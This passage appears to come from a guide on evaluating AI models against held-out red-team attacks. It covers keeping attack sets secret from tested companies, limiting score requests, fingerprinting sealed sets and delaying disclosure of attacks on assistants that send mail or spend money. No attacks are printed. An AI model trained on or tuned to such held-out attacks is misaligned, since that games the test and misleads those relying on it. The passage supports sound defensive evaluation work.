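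Outside evaluation can expose the held-out attacks to the company being tested. When an evaluator tests a company's model over the internet, every attack passes through the company's servers, so the company could have a copy of the whole set after one round. The evaluator needs either an agreement that the company will not store the inputs or a copy of the model to run on its own machines. The evaluator should also limit how often the company can request a score, so that nobody uses the held-out attacks to choose between versions of the model.

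Developers can keep the held-out attacks secret at first and publish them later. Before training starts, they publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the sealed set, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single attack. After the release, they let an auditor compare the set with the fingerprint and with the training data. They publish the attacks once they have retired them and the affected companies have had time to fix their models. Readers can then check the claim themselves, perhaps a year after the release.

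Researchers working with small research models and well-known attack methods have little reason to wait and should publish everything immediately. Delaying publication makes more sense for new attacks on assistants that can already send mail or spend money.
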